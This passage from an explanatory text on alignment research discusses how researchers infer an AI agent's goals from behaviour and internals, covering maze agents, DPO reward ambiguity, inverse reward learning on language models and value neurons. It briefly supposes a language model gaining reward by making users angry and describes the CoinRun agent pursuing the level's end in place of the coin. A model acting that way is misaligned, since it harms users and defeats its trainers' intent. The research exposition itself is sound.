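Earlier training matters as well as variety. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve had one goal throughout, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They fitted a score to each object, so that the probability of choosing one object over another was a softmax of the two scores. The scores correctly predicted which object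 was chosen more often in 89.7% of pairs left out of the fit, although training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

Goals learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red crosses and then red rings would therefore tend to value rings less than one trained on black crosses and then red rings. Both agents have the same reward in the final stage, so that reward alone would not be enough to predict their behaviour. Brown and Young's simplified model of training uses the whole training history, and they report that it also predicts the behaviour of agents with kinds of history it wasn't fitted to.

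Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So anyone who assumed that networks generally prefer shapes would have predicted the wrong goal for that agent.

These tests show which object an agent goes to, but not always why. An agent trained on red crosses that goes to a black cross may want crosses of any colour, or may mistake the black cross for its goal. Moving the coin around would also not distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants to finish the level alive, because reaching the coin always ends the level.

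### What comparisons of replies leave open

A language model is a network that generates text, and its state at the start of a task is the prompt x, the text it has to respond to. When engineers train one on human feedback, raters compare two replies to the same prompt. In the softmax model of raters, their choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards r(x,y) of the two replies. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves that difference unchanged, so all the probabilities stay the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the trained model doesn't change either. Engineers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence between the new model π and the original model π_ref. The best policy is then

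π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) over all replies and makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by exp(f(x)/λ), so the policy is unchanged. This is potential shaping in a task with only one step. There is no next state, so the shaping term is just −Φ(x).

For example, suppose the original model gives two replies equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and λ = 1. The trained model gives the better reply 73.1% of the time. It would do the same if the rewards were 11 and 10.

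The extra function of the prompt does no harm while engineers train the model on one reply at a time. But if the learned reward were 5 higher for every reply to an angry message, a model trained on that reward over whole conversations could get more reward by making users angry.

Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

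Rafailov and colleagues use this to train a model directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward first, because the last term depends only on the prompt and cancels. The first term closely resembles the log-policy reward and is weak evidence about goals for the same reason. If a programming error changed the model's replies, the resulting policy would also be optimal for some reward of this form, provided that the set of possible replies stayed the same.

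### Inferring a language model's reward from its text

Researchers have tried to infer a simpler reward, which people could inspect and reuse. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic (abusive or offensive) text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one. They paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of numbers from the model's internal representation of the text, and they had to learn only the weights.

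On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Both slightly outperformed the classifier that supplied the true reward, so these results are weaker evidence of recovery than they appear: the test measures how well the inferred rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the reward used in training. The pairs already contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, so the method would probably have found a toxicity score whatever else training had changed. In a simpler experiment with one-word completions, Joselowitz and colleagues directly compared how the inferred and true rewards ordered the completions and found a rank correlation of 0.40.

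They also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies to a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before training | Trained with the true reward | Trained with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

Training barely changed the larger model, yet the reward inferred from it was the more accurate toxicity classifier. A likely explanation is that a larger model's internal representations make toxicity easier to detect, whether or not training has changed its behaviour.

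Joselowitz and colleagues fitted a reward over 60 rounds and saved a version after each one. Eight of these versions classified the sentences about equally well but disagreed about the size of the rewards, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly favouring non-toxic text. They consider this variety a strength because it reflects the range of human preferences. But the models they studied had learned from a single classifier, so there was no range of preferences to reflect, and the variety instead shows how little the data constrained the reward.

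In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards, which makes the ambiguity explicit. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, again using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Their data were pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, and they treated the trained model's reply as preferred. *IR³* (2026), which fits a separate reward network to similar data, gives a justification for this. If training has reached the optimum in Rafailov's formula, the original model's probabilities and Z(x) cancel, and the chance of correctly guessing which reply came from the trained model is a softmax of the rewards. Any function of the prompt added to the reward also cancels.

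Bou and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming that the reward depends only on the reply. They also assume it is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's reply than for the original model's in about 75% of pairs. Even the true reward would not be higher in every pair, because the original model often writes inoffensive text too. On a separate test of helpfulness, the figure was about 73%.

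Bou and colleagues process the data in five batches, using the distribution from each batch as the starting point for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the distribution's volume, which was −196 with one round and −897 after five. Accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%. They conclude that the procedure makes the reward more identifiable. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the same data arrive in one batch or five, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from their approximation.

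The approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, which can hide the ambiguity it is meant to measure. For example, if insults and exclamation marks always occur together in the data, and a text with both loses 2 points, the penalty could be for the insults, the exclamation marks, or any mixture of the two. No amount of such data would show how to divide it. But the approximation would settle near −1 for each, and its estimated uncertainty would shrink as the data accumulated, so a shrinking distribution doesn't establish that the ambiguity has gone.

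The reported uncertainty is more useful for recognising unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected replies. Ranking replies by the uncertainty of their reward put an affected reply above an unaffected one about 87% of the time. Ranking them by an ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance.

The most informative test was to retrain the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later batches, its replies were fluent and about as non-toxic as those of a model trained on the true reward. Retraining pushes a model towards text that the original pairs didn't contain, where rewards that matched on the pairs may differ. The test can therefore expose a bad reward, but many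 rewards could pass it. Success also shows only that the reward produces the intended behaviour on this task, not that the audited model has the corresponding goal. An observer who watched CoinRun agents on the training levels could likewise infer a reward for collecting coins and use it to train a successful player.

### Two programs that make the same call

Examining an agent's internal workings might identify its goals when its behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding, though either choice would end the hand, with the winner collecting the money.

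Alice may call because she wants the money, or because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her probability of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Although both versions call, anyone who could read the programs would know which Alice wanted the money.

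But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the variable labelled as Alice's probability of winning in the second program is really Bob's. The program then calls when Bob is likely to lose, so this Alice wants the money too and has decided that he is bluffing. The instructions are the same under both readings, and only the meaning of one number differs. The numbers inside a brain or a neural network have no names, so a researcher has to work out what they represent.

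Both programs contain an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, so finding that variable isn't enough either. The programs differ in how they use it. If a researcher artificially raised the estimate, the Alice who wants money would become more likely to call, and the Alice who wants Bob to win would become less likely to. This experiment would provide evidence about her goal that her call in the original hand didn't, but the researcher must already know whose chance of winning the number represents.

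### Value signals inside networks

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent by a method in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's output is therefore a labelled value signal, which training uses to determine which actions went better than expected. The researchers compared this output for 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

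Someone who treated the critic's output as the agent's goal would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor walked straight through it. The critic's label correctly describes its job in training, but it doesn't follow that the actor was pursuing what the critic valued.

Language models contain similar signals that nobody deliberately labelled. Earlier studies had used a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether its answer would be correct. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this predictive information to a small subset of neurons. It calls some of them value neurons because they predict the value of the model's current state. Its intervention experiments show that these neurons are specifically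 related to reward. It calls others dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal the difference between expected and actual reward. The paper uses the value neurons to estimate the model's confidence in its answers and the dopamine neurons to guide a search for better answers.

Many combinations of reward and beliefs produce the same values, so a value signal doesn't show which outcomes are ends and which are means. The signal may not reflect a goal at all. A model could track its chance of answering correctly without having correctness as a goal, just as the Alice who wants to lose still has to estimate her chance of winning. Interfering with the signal can show that the model uses it, but can show what the model uses it for only if the possible goals would lead to different changes in behaviour.

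The signal that gives dopamine neurons their name has a similar limit. In reinforcement learning, the difference between expected and actual reward is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the reward after potential shaping with V as the potential. On its own, it scores means as if they were ends. But if researchers could measure both signals exactly and knew the discount, they could calculate the reward as δ + V(s) − γV(s′). In the two-state example, an optimal agent that moves from s0 to s1 has δ = 0, V(s0) = 1 and V(s1) = 2, which gives a reward of 0 for the move. When it stays in s1, the same calculation gives 1. Both are correct. Estimating confidence and guiding a search require much less precision, because they work as long as higher readings tend to go with better answers.

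The best theoretical case for looking inside an agent comes from soft-optimal agents, where measuring V would be enough to recover the reward, even without δ. The agent's behaviour leaves only v, its soft value function, undetermined in the formula r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. If researchers could read the values 1.76 and 2.46 from the agent's internals, the formula would give its true reward.

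The reading also has to be on the right scale. If researchers found the right signal but took its values to be 3.52 and 4.92, twice their true size, they would infer these rewards:

| State | Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | 0 | 0.88 |
| s0 | switch | 0 | 0.53 |
| s1 | stay | 1 | 2.23 |
| s1 | switch | 0 | 1.58 |

The agent would seem to prefer leaving s1 to staying in s0, although it is indifferent between them. The inferred reward still reproduces its policy perfectly. Researchers could set the scale with an outcome whose value to the agent they already knew. For a network, the obvious choice is the reward it was trained on, but the CoinRun agent shows that they can't assume the network learned to pursue that reward.
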